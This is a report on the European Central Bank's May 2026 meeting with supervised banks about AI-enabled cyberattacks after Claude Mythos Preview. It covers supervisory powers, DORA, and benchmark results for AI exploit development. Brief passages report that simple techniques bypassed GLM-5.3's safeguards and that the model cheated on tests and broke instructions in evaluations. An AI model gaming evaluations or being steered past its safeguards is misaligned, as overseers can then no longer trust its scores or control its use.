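# The ECB's meeting with banks on 26 May 2026 about cyber risks from Claude Mythos Preview

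## What had the ECB already told banks about cybersecurity?

On 26 May 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) met online with the large euro-area banks it supervises to discuss AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. These included, in particular, Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic had announced some weeks earlier and made available only to selected organisations.

Shortly before the meeting, Frank Elderson, the ECB's second most senior bank supervisor, told the *Financial Times* that the ECB had been working with banks for years on "a whole range of issues on cyber security", according to Bloomberg Law's *ECB Convenes Banks to Fix Flaws Exposed by AI Models, FT Says* (2026). He said that all of these issues were still valid, but that progress in AI meant banks had to deal with them faster. The issues include how a bank recovers from an attack and how well it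 finds flaws in its own systems.

A few terms recur throughout:

- A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use.
- An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to attack a system.
- A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists yet, usually because the software's maker does not know of it.
- A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability.

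Supervisors classify all of this as information and communication technology (ICT) risk, the risk that a bank's computer systems, or those it rents from others, will fail or be hacked.

### The supervisor and its banks

Besides setting interest rates, the ECB has supervised banks since November 2014, working with national authorities through the Single Supervisory Mechanism. It directly supervises only "significant" banks. According to the Bundesbank's *Cooperation in the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, a bank is significant if it has assets of at least €30 billion or 20% of national GDP, or if it is one of the three largest in its country. National authorities supervise the rest, and the ECB oversees them indirectly. The ECB reviews every bank's status once a year, so the number of significant banks changes slightly. Its *List of supervised banks* had 112 names in April 2026, while FStech's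 *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks* cited a *Financial Times* figure of about 111.

Several of these banks belong to groups from outside the EU. The ECB (2019) began supervising subsidiaries of J.P. Morgan, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and the Swiss bank UBS in 2019, after those groups moved business because of Brexit. J.P. Morgan SE, a subsidiary of the largest US bank, has a full banking licence, and its *Pillar 3 Report Q1 2026* (2026) confirms that it is a significant institution. In May 2026 its parent, JPMorgan Chase, had access to Mythos and no European bank did, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*. The ECB therefore supervised a subsidiary of a bank with access as well as banks without it.

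Each significant bank deals with the ECB mainly through its own Joint Supervisory Team, which brings together ECB staff and national supervisors. The team regularly reviews the bank, proposes inspections, and makes sure the ECB's decisions take effect. The ECB explains in *Joint Supervisory Teams* that a coordinator at the ECB leads the team for three to five years and generally comes from a different country than the bank. Sub-coordinators from the national authorities each take a topic or a region.

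The Supervisory Board sits above the teams and sets the priorities for the whole system. Claudia Buch chairs it. Elderson, the vice-chair, also sits on the ECB's Executive Board and did most of the public talking about Mythos in May and June.

### What the ECB can make a bank do

Much of what the ECB tells banks has no legal force of its own. Elderson explained why in *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026), an interview for the ECB's supervision newsletter two weeks before the meeting. Binding obligations come from EU regulations, which apply directly, and from EU directives once each country has written them into national law. The ECB's guides instead contain supervisory expectations, which explain how the ECB reads the law, and sometimes examples of good practice. A bank can comply fully without following any of these examples if it has other practices that suit its risks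 better.

Banks have complained that supervisors sometimes apply the guides as if they were law. Elderson acknowledged the complaint and said that the ECB was training its staff on this. A few weeks later, in a footnote to his 3 June speech, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (Elderson, 2026), he noted that any good practices the ECB pointed out to banks on AI would also not be binding.

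The ECB can turn a non-binding expectation into a binding decision that orders a bank to fix a weakness by a set date, and can add a penalty payment that grows with every day of delay. The best-documented example is climate risk. In its annual report on supervision, the ECB (2026) counted 37 binding decisions on climate and nature risks in 2023 and 2024, 31 of which carried such penalties. The vast majority of banks complied before the deadline.

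The ECB can also fine a bank for a past breach of the rules. In February 2026 it imposed €12.18 million in penalties on J.P. Morgan SE for years of understating its risks (Markets Media, *ECB Fines J.P. Morgan for Misreporting Capital Requirements*, 2026). The case did not concern cybersecurity, but it shows that the ECB gives no special treatment to the European arm of a Wall Street group.

Capital is the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb a bank's losses. Pillar 1 requirements set the minimum capital that every bank must hold against credit, market and operational risks. Pillar 2 requirements add an amount specific to each bank for risks that Pillar 1 covers badly or not at all. The ECB sets this amount in the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), the regular review in which each Joint Supervisory Team scores its bank. Pillar 2 guidance is an amount that the ECB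 would like a bank to hold above its requirements.

Capital offers banks limited protection against hackers, though. Elderson gave the example of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. Its finances were strong when ransomware hit its New York branch in 2023, but the attack still disrupted its settlement of trades in US government bonds. The bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations. More capital would not have helped, so supervisors rely on rules about systems and plans instead.

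### DORA, the binding rules

Those rules are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation from December 2022 that has applied since January 2025. As a regulation, it binds banks directly. Elderson said in the newsletter interview that whatever banks did about AI models would have to be in line with it.

A bank must have a board-approved framework for technology risk that covers how it assesses and detects cyber threats, as the law firm Linklaters notes in *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). The board has to approve the framework so that directors cannot later treat a failure as the IT department's responsibility.

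Under DORA, banks must also report major technology incidents to their supervisors, on standard templates and by fixed deadlines. These rules replaced the ECB's own reporting scheme, and figures from before and after the switch are not comparable. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28*, from late 2025, said that reports of significant cyber incidents had doubled in recent years, but Elderson pointed out that the rise is visible only up to the end of 2024. DORA has different thresholds, includes operational failures that involved no attacker, and produces fewer cyber reports than the old scheme did. A lower count for 2025 therefore does not show that attacks fell.

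A third duty is testing. The most demanding test under DORA is the threat-led penetration test, in which testers imitate real attackers and supervisors learn whether the bank notices, responds and recovers. The ECB is the authority responsible for these tests at significant banks and set up a team to oversee them. They should reveal more than a questionnaire because a bank has to show that its defences work.

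The last set of duties concerns third-party providers, the outside companies that supply banks with software, cloud computing and other technology. A bank must assess and monitor the risks these companies bring, set clear contracts, keep control over the arrangements and maintain a register of them. The ECB collected the registers for the first time in 2025. It found that banks were relying more on outside providers and that a few firms, especially cloud companies, dominated. Banks would have trouble replacing them or taking the work back in-house. DORA also allows direct oversight of the most critical providers. The ECB expected this to start in January 2026 and said it would not replace the banks' own checks.

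### The 2024 stress test

In January 2024, before DORA applied, the ECB launched a cyber resilience stress test, and it announced the outcome that July. The test supplies much of the public evidence on how euro-area banks would cope with a serious attack. The scenario assumed that every preventive measure had failed and that an attack had severely affected the databases of each bank's core systems. The ECB then tested how the bank would respond.

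The ECB supervised 113 banks at the time and included 109 of them in the test, leaving out the other four for reasons such as restructuring. All 109 answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. A sample of 28, chosen to cover different countries and types of bank, also had to actually recover IT systems, provide evidence that the recovery had worked, and host a visit from supervisors.

To show that it could respond, a bank had to activate its crisis plans, communicate with customers, service providers and the police, work out which services the attack would affect, and find workarounds to keep operating until its systems were restored. To show that it could recover, it had to restore data from backups, coordinate with its critical providers, get the damaged areas running again and then revise its plans based on what had gone wrong.

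The ECB (2024) concluded that banks had response and recovery frameworks but needed to improve them. It wanted banks to have continuity and recovery plans that covered a wide enough range of attacks, meet their own recovery targets, properly assess their dependence on critical technology providers, and estimate the direct and indirect costs of an attack. The Star's *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024) adds that banks had to strengthen their backup measures. To avoid helping hackers, the ECB named no banks and gave little detail. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses were widespread or limited to a few banks.

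The ECB gave each bank individual feedback and used the results in its 2024 SREP. The results did not affect Pillar 2 guidance because the exercise was not about capital.

Elderson said banks had addressed almost three-quarters of the findings by June 2026. This is decent progress, but the rest were still open nearly two years after the test, even though the ECB had made cyber resilience a priority throughout that time. Elderson did not say how serious the remaining findings were, though banks presumably fixed the easier problems first.

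The scenario is a larger limitation when it comes to Mythos. It assumed that prevention had already failed, so a good result is evidence that a bank can recover, but hardly any evidence of how quickly it finds and fixes vulnerabilities before someone exploits them.

### The weaknesses on record by 2025

For prevention the better source is a separate review of basic security measures at a group of banks, which supervisors summarised in the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP*. They saw room for improvement at some banks in four areas:

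- vulnerability scanning and testing, which means searching the bank's own systems for flaws
- identity and access management, which determines who can log in to what
- hardening, which means removing functions and default settings that a system does not need and an intruder might use
- network segmentation, which divides a network into compartments so that someone who breaks into one cannot wander into the next

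These are routine security matters and not specific to AI. But a bank that scans poorly learns of its flaws late, and in a poorly divided network even a small flaw can let an attacker get far into the bank's systems. The ECB did not say how many banks it meant by "some".

A 2024 review of outsourcing at ten significant banks found much the same deficiencies as a similar exercise the year before. They were in how banks planned their outsourcing, assessed its risks, prepared to leave a provider (their exit strategies) and arranged to keep services going. The ECB planned to add 13 more banks in 2025. If each round covered different banks, as the plan to add more suggests, the repeated findings point to a common problem in the sector more than to a few banks that failed to act on earlier criticism.

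Banks also scored poorly on ICT risk in the SREP, which rates risk from 1 (low) to 4 (high). In 2025 the average overall score across 105 banks improved to 2.5, the best since 2016, but the average for ICT risk was 3.03, the worst of any component. The ECB attributed the difficulties partly to growing digitalisation and reliance on outsourcing, and partly to DORA's new requirements, which can make a bank look worse by raising the standard it must meet. The score therefore doesn't reflect poor controls alone. Still, the following year's review found deficiencies at 92% of banks, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026).

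The ECB's formal response looks surprisingly modest. Alongside its scores, the ECB issues "qualitative measures", in which it tells a bank to fix a particular shortcoming. In the 2025 review, 40% of the new measures concerned credit risk and only 10% concerned operational risk, which includes cybersecurity and had the worst scores. The ECB counted 139 credit-risk measures, which implies roughly 35 on operational risk, or about one for every three banks.

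That comparison is imperfect because the figures leave out older measures still in force and anything supervisors ordered outside the review, for instance after an inspection. The ECB had also decided to issue fewer measures and concentrate on the most serious problems, and the total fell by about 30% in a year. But the comparison fits Elderson's description of issues on which the ECB had been "engaging" with banks. The ECB seems to have applied much of the pressure through dialogue, reviews and follow-up, keeping formal orders in reserve.

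No cyber incident had threatened the survival of a major bank or shaken the financial system, and Elderson counted finance among the sectors best prepared for attacks. He credited years of investment by banks and steady attention from supervisors, who since 2023 had also rehearsed their own response to a large-scale attack, including one that affects their own computers. He argued that these efforts had raised the "price of admission" for attackers and sent many of them to easier targets. This explanation is plausible, though Elderson was a supervisor assessing the results of supervision. It also depends on attacks staying expensive, and he went on to say that AI would probably make them cheaper and that some banks were still poorly prepared.

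Before Mythos appeared, the ECB had drawn on these findings to plan its supervisory work for 2026 to 2028. It scheduled two campaigns of on-site inspections at the more vulnerable banks, one on cybersecurity and one on third-party risk, as well as threat-led penetration tests and a closer look at how selected banks would cope if a major cloud provider failed. It also planned to review how banks manage changes to their systems, because such changes are often the main cause of unplanned outages. Every patch is such a change, so a bank that handles changes badly has a reason to install patches slowly.

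Those plans also covered AI, but mostly as something banks would use. In late 2025 the ECB warned that a bank could open critical vulnerabilities in its systems if it underestimated the security risks of an AI application before deploying it. By 13 May 2026 Elderson was calling Mythos a "game-changer" in cybersecurity, and he described a danger from attackers who might soon have a similar tool, whether or not a bank used AI.

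## What could Claude Mythos Preview do that worried supervisors?

In an interview in the ECB's newsletter on 13 May, Elderson gave three reasons for calling Mythos a game-changer. It could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself, at a speed and scale far beyond earlier tools. It could combine seemingly minor flaws into attacks that used to take teams of experts several days. And it could work backwards from a patch to an exploit in hours, a task that had taken people weeks.

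He described this as the ECB's "current understanding". The three points closely match what Anthropic published when it announced the model on 7 April, so most of the evidence comes from the company that built Mythos and sells access to it. Outside testers checked parts of it, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023.

Mythos is a general-purpose language model. Anthropic did not explicitly train it to hack, according to the company's technical report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Its hacking skills came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Other developers were pursuing the same improvements, so they could expect similar skills in their own models.

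### Finding and exploiting flaws at scale

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet and asked Mythos to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and either reported a flaw or concluded that there was none. The team ran many copies at once and gave each a different file, starting with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

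In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The flaw was found in a set of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer price.

Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The researchers thought the flaw would be hard to exploit, which makes it less alarming.

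The most serious case they described in detail was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. It let an attacker without an account take complete control of servers that ran a particular file-sharing service. Mythos found the flaw and wrote a working exploit within hours, with no human help after the initial request. Mythos did worse against Linux. It found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not get past the system's layered defences to exploit any of them.

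The press figure of "thousands" of zero-days comes from the Glasswing announcement. The technical report, which is worded more carefully, refers to thousands of flaws that the model itself had rated high or critical in severity. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. Their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%, and Anthropic extrapolated from these results. The agreement is good, but Anthropic sent the contractors the flaws that looked most severe, so the 198 were not a random sample. "Thousands" was a reasonable estimate in April, but not a count of confirmed flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic publication, reports that the number found through Glasswing had passed 10,000 by late September.

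An attacker also has to turn a flaw into an exploit, and Mythos improved on earlier models more at this step. Anthropic gave Mythos 50 groups of crashes that its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Mythos had five attempts per group to develop an exploit that ran an attacker's code. It produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control 29 more times. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. If all 181 successes came from those 250 attempts, Mythos succeeded about 72% of the time.

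However, the test was easier than attacking a real browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the set-up left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Almost every successful attempt also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos still outperformed the older models.

The press also reported that Mythos wrote working exploits on the first attempt in over 83% of cases. This figure probably comes from a different test, called CyberGym, in which a model gets a description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to reproduce it, in practice by making the program crash. Mythos did this in 83% of 1,507 tasks, with one try at each. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the score as 83.1% and describes CyberGym as a test of the ability to exploit flaws, which could explain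 how crashes came to be reported as "working exploits". The figure doesn't measure how often Mythos could break into a system.

Harder tests became available in May. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported Mythos's results on two new academic benchmarks:

- ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and keeps that engine's defences on. Mythos gained the ability to run its own code with 21 of them. No other model managed this even once in the same set-up.
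- ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws in a wider range of software, with a two-hour limit and with security defences turned off in the main test. Mythos exploited the intended flaw 157 times, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

Mythos had a 17% success rate on ExploitGym. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60–70% of the benchmark's flaws could lead to code execution, so Mythos succeeded on roughly a quarter of the flaws where success was possible. Anthropic ran the Mythos trials on both benchmarks itself, and ExploitBench's creators verified the results on theirs.

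### Combining minor flaws into serious attacks

Modern operating systems have several layers of defence, so a single flaw often gives an attacker very little. For example, one flaw may only reveal part of a computer's memory, and another may only allow a small change to it. Elderson noted that banks had typically patched such minor flaws in longer cycles.

Carlini and colleagues reported nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos combined two, three or sometimes four Linux flaws into a working exploit. These exploits let an attacker with an ordinary user account take complete control of the machine. The attacker would still need to get that account, or find some other way in, first.

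Mythos also found and combined flaws in several web browsers without help. Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model to make the results more severe. In one case, this joint work produced a web page that gave an attacker access to the core of a visitor's operating system. Anthropic withheld the details because nobody had fixed the flaws yet.

Some support comes from companies that used the model on their own software. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noted that Mythos could combine low-severity flaws into high-severity exploits, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the AI research group Epoch AI.

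Attacking a company also means linking many steps across many computers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

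Mythos did not complete AISI's other simulation, which imitates a site with industrial control systems. AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck in the office-IT part. The version that Anthropic gave its partners did later complete this simulation too, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI, which found that some outside tests had used an earlier, weaker version.

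The Anthropic system card also summarises tests by outside partners on networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Mythos could attack small networks of this kind from start to finish without help, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. The ECB had already found the kind of basic weaknesses that Mythos exploited at some banks.

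### Turning patches into exploits

A published patch shows an attacker where the flaw was, and systems that have not installed it remain vulnerable. In April, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the system. More than half of the attempts succeeded. Of the two exploits the team described in detail, one took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Skilled researchers have historically needed days to weeks for such work.

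These flaws were old enough that Mythos's training data might have included other people's exploits for them, and in a few cases Mythos did refer to published walkthroughs. The researchers doubted that this explained the results, because Mythos had written equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws. Both exploits they described required a permission that most well-secured machines disable.

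A later Anthropic test avoided the memory problem by using only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported the results on 8 June, almost four weeks after Elderson's interview. Mythos could crash Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws tested in the system's core, and it developed eight full exploits that raised an attacker's privileges. Its first proof of concept took 31 minutes, and its slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours. The eight exploits cost about $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each. Mythos also built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches.

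Elderson's "matter of hours, or even faster" holds up well, though Mythos failed to produce a full exploit for more than half of the patches. That is a minor drawback for an attacker, who at $2,000 per success can try every patch a software company releases and use whichever exploits work.

### The sceptics' case

The best-supported objection, which AISI itself acknowledged, is that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. A large bank would normally have staff watching for intruders.

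Mythos was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text a model could process in one attempt, so a patient attacker with more money might get further. Many of Anthropic's exploits also worked on individual systems with all their defences on. Those exploits are good evidence that Mythos could defeat hardened software, but they don't show whether it could move through a bank's network unnoticed.

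Another objection is that most of the published discoveries were in open-source software, where Mythos could read the code, but an attacker would rarely have the code of a bank's own systems. Anthropic answered that Mythos could also reconstruct plausible source code from a finished program and search it for flaws. Carlini and colleagues said they had found flaws this way in closed-source browsers and operating systems.

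In April outsiders could not check this, because none of those flaws had a public patch. Anthropic published only digital fingerprints of some reports, which would later let readers confirm that it already had the reports at the time. The method requires a copy of the program. Attackers can get one for Windows, but usually not for software that a bank wrote and runs on its own servers, so that software is probably safer from this kind of search. But banks also depend on widely used products, and Anthropic says Linux runs most of the world's servers.

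The strongest objection to Anthropic's account was that cheaper models could find the same flaws. AISLE, a startup, said that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library, Mythos found one low-severity flaw and reported four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than the AI tools the project already used.

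Epoch AI accepted much of this. It found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch concluded that Mythos was better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result does not show that the small models are equal to Mythos.

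Epoch agreed with Anthropic on exploits. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Mythos was clearly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the newer, harder tests. Some sceptics had said that GPT-5.5 scored about as well and had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch attributed the apparent tie to tests of the earlier version of Mythos and to benchmarks on which both models were near the maximum score.

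The argument that cheaper models can find the same flaws should hardly reassure banks. If it is right, attackers could already find those flaws, and keeping Mythos from the public protects less than Anthropic suggested. Banks would then have more reason to follow Elderson's advice to act quickly, even though Anthropic's claim to have built something unique would be weaker.

### How quickly other models caught up

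Elderson expected the period before such abilities spread to be "likely short, maybe even very short". On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at Mythos's level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, so late November 2026 at the earliest. A month later, the leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

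The main worry was open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw the models, and users can often remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI added that the gap did not predict when an open model would repeat Mythos's jump. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, also judged GLM-5.2 to be well behind the strongest closed American models.

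Its successor, GLM-5.3, followed within weeks. Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, announced the model on 14 August and said it had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The model reportedly beat newer American models on the CyberGym security test but did less well on others. Zhipu said the release would help defenders, a claim with some basis. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the AI company Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards stopped American models from helping.

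On 29 September Anthropic said that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had reason to stress the danger, but it was also conceding that its own head start was over. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the result as close to Mythos but not equal. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model succeeded at multistage attacks in a test by the security company Irregular, but broke instructions in separate evaluations. Some of its scores on other tests may therefore be inflated.

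In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It based this on GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so the estimate puts it level with closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. This suggests that GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos in cybersecurity overall, even if it came close on exploits.

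GLM-5.3 could turn security patches into working exploits, which was what Elderson had feared most about patches. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox security fixes before the finished update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 used such fixes to produce working exploits for six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords. The cost was about half of what Anthropic had reported in June for Mythos's Windows exploits, although the targets were different and the figures are only roughly comparable.

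By December 2026 Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's strongest model for cyber work. Mythos 5 followed on 9 June and was modestly better, completing 37% of the tasks in one test of multistage attacks, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI. In October Anthropic named Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models and offered them with fewer restrictions to vetted security professionals. Mythos Preview was thus weaker than the best closed models but probably still somewhat stronger than GLM-5.3, which anyone could download.

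## What happened at the meeting, and what were banks asked to do?

There are no known public minutes of the 26 May meeting. The evidence comes from an interview Elderson gave beforehand, an anonymous source who knew the agenda, and short remarks by ECB officials over the following week. These accounts are fairly consistent. Several hundred people met online, a US bank with access to Mythos gave a presentation, and the ECB wanted the discussion to help with "action plans". Much less is known about what the participants told each other.

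By the time of the meeting, the ECB had been asking banks about Mythos for weeks, and American, Canadian and British authorities had issued their own warnings.

### How authorities reacted in April

The US government acted before the ECB did. On Tuesday 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to the Treasury in Washington. They wanted to make sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

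The chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase was the only head of a major bank who could not attend, according to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*. His absence probably mattered little, since Anthropic had invited JPMorgan Chase to test the model.

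The press called this meeting urgent, but it was also convenient, because many of the executives were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, an industry group. Most of the details come from anonymous sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that he also said the bankers had been in town that day and that Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury".

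Other governments followed within days. Canadian officials discussed Mythos with bank executives at a cybersecurity meeting on 10 April. On 15 April, two British ministers warned businesses in an open letter that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model AISI had tested before. Reuters' *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model* (2026) reports both steps and contains the earliest information on the ECB's own plans.

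One anonymous source told Reuters that ECB supervisors were gathering information about the model and intended to use their regular contacts with bank staff to ask how well prepared the banks were. Unlike the Americans, they had not scheduled a special meeting with top management. The ECB declined to comment.

This approach was slower but reasonable for the ECB. It has a Joint Supervisory Team for every significant bank, so it can question all of them without bringing their leaders together. It also knew less than the Americans did, because Anthropic had not given European regulators access to the model. The drawback is that these conversations are confidential, and the ECB has not published the questions or the banks' answers.

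European banks and officials sounded calm in public. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority (the EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules), said cyber threats came up at every one of its board meetings, according to RTÉ's *European banks can withstand current shocks, watchdog head says*. Deutsche Bank chief executive Christian Sewing, speaking as head of the Association of German Banks, said on 20 April that Mythos was no cause for panic but something to consider in daily risk management. Bloomberg's *German Banks Aren't Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says* (2026) adds that his association had set up a working group to advise banks, especially smaller ones. A banking lobby has an interest in reassuring customers, so Sewing's statement is weak evidence that banks were ready.

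Regulators were also unsure how soon to make rules. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in the Financial Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) that regulators who act too early may miss the target and distort how the technology develops, while those who wait too long may find things out of control. Some officials elsewhere doubted that countries would coordinate at all, given geopolitical tensions.

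### From questions to a meeting

The ECB set out its position publicly on 13 May, in Elderson's newsletter interview. He said the situation was urgent and that more capable models could follow Mythos in quick succession. He also gave banks their first specific public instructions, which were to look for flaws using the AI tools they already had, fix even minor ones right away, and update their plans for severe disruption.

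That same week, Reuters reported that large US banks with early access to Mythos were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses in their systems, according to Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). The figure is hard to judge without knowing how serious the weaknesses were, but it suggests that Mythos was finding real problems at well-funded banks and that European competitors could learn from those banks.

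Two days later the Bank of England, the British finance ministry (HM Treasury) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, published a joint statement. They claimed that current frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and do so faster, more cheaply and on a greater scale. This claim was stronger than AISI's tests supported, because the simulated networks in those tests had no active defenders.

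The statement covered both financial firms and market infrastructure. RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* lists the areas in which the authorities expected action:

- governance by the board
- investment and staffing
- managing vulnerabilities
- risks from third parties
- protecting networks
- responding to incidents and recovering from them

Despite that article's title, the statement added no requirements but signalled how the FCA expected firms to apply existing ones, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026).

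The British list is close to what ECB officials asked for over the following weeks. The main difference was that British banks could read it all in one official document in mid-May, while euro-area banks had to gather the ECB's views from a newsletter, the press, a conference call and whatever their supervisors had told them privately.

The *Financial Times*, which had interviewed Elderson, reported the ECB's meeting on Sunday 24 May, two days before it took place. Bloomberg Law picked up the story that evening. The *Financial Times* article, *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws*, called the meeting "hastily arranged" and noted that the ECB often holds scheduled meetings with banks but relatively rarely calls ad hoc ones about a single issue.

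None of the accounts explains why the ECB decided to hold a special meeting after all. It may have come to see the threat as more serious as it learned more. The reports about US banks may also have influenced the decision, because regular supervision is a poor way to share what one bank has learned with others. Each Joint Supervisory Team deals with its own bank and has to protect that bank's confidential information. If the ECB wanted banks to hear directly from a bank that had used Mythos, it needed to bring them together.

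### What the accounts of 26 May contain

Elderson told the Financial Times that he wanted to hear how banks assessed the situation, let them share experiences, and underline how important the issue was. The newspaper put more stress on the warning, reporting that the ECB would urge banks to speed up work to protect their systems and would press US banks that had used the latest models to share information with European rivals.

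AFP's *ECB hosts online meeting on AI cybersecurity challenge* gives the fullest account published after the meeting. AFP's source said that Elderson organised the meeting and that more than 300 participants from industry, the public sector and representative associations came together to share experiences and available information and to discuss common challenges. The source said the meeting was meant to support "the preparation of action plans" and that the exchanges would continue.

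AFP described its source as familiar with the agenda, so the source knew what the organisers planned but not necessarily how the discussion went. The source also did not specify whose action plans these were. The source probably meant the banks' own plans, because the ECB (2026) wrote to bank chief executives in July, and each significant bank then had to submit an action plan by 31 October. If so, the ECB was already considering such plans in May, though there is no evidence that it set a deadline or prescribed their contents at the meeting.

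According to Reuters, ECB vice-president Luis de Guindos told reporters on 27 May that a US bank with access to Mythos had given a presentation at the meeting. On 3 June, Elderson told a Goldman Sachs conference in Zurich that the ECB had brought supervised banks together to discuss what frontier AI models meant for their resilience and "the practical actions needed in response".

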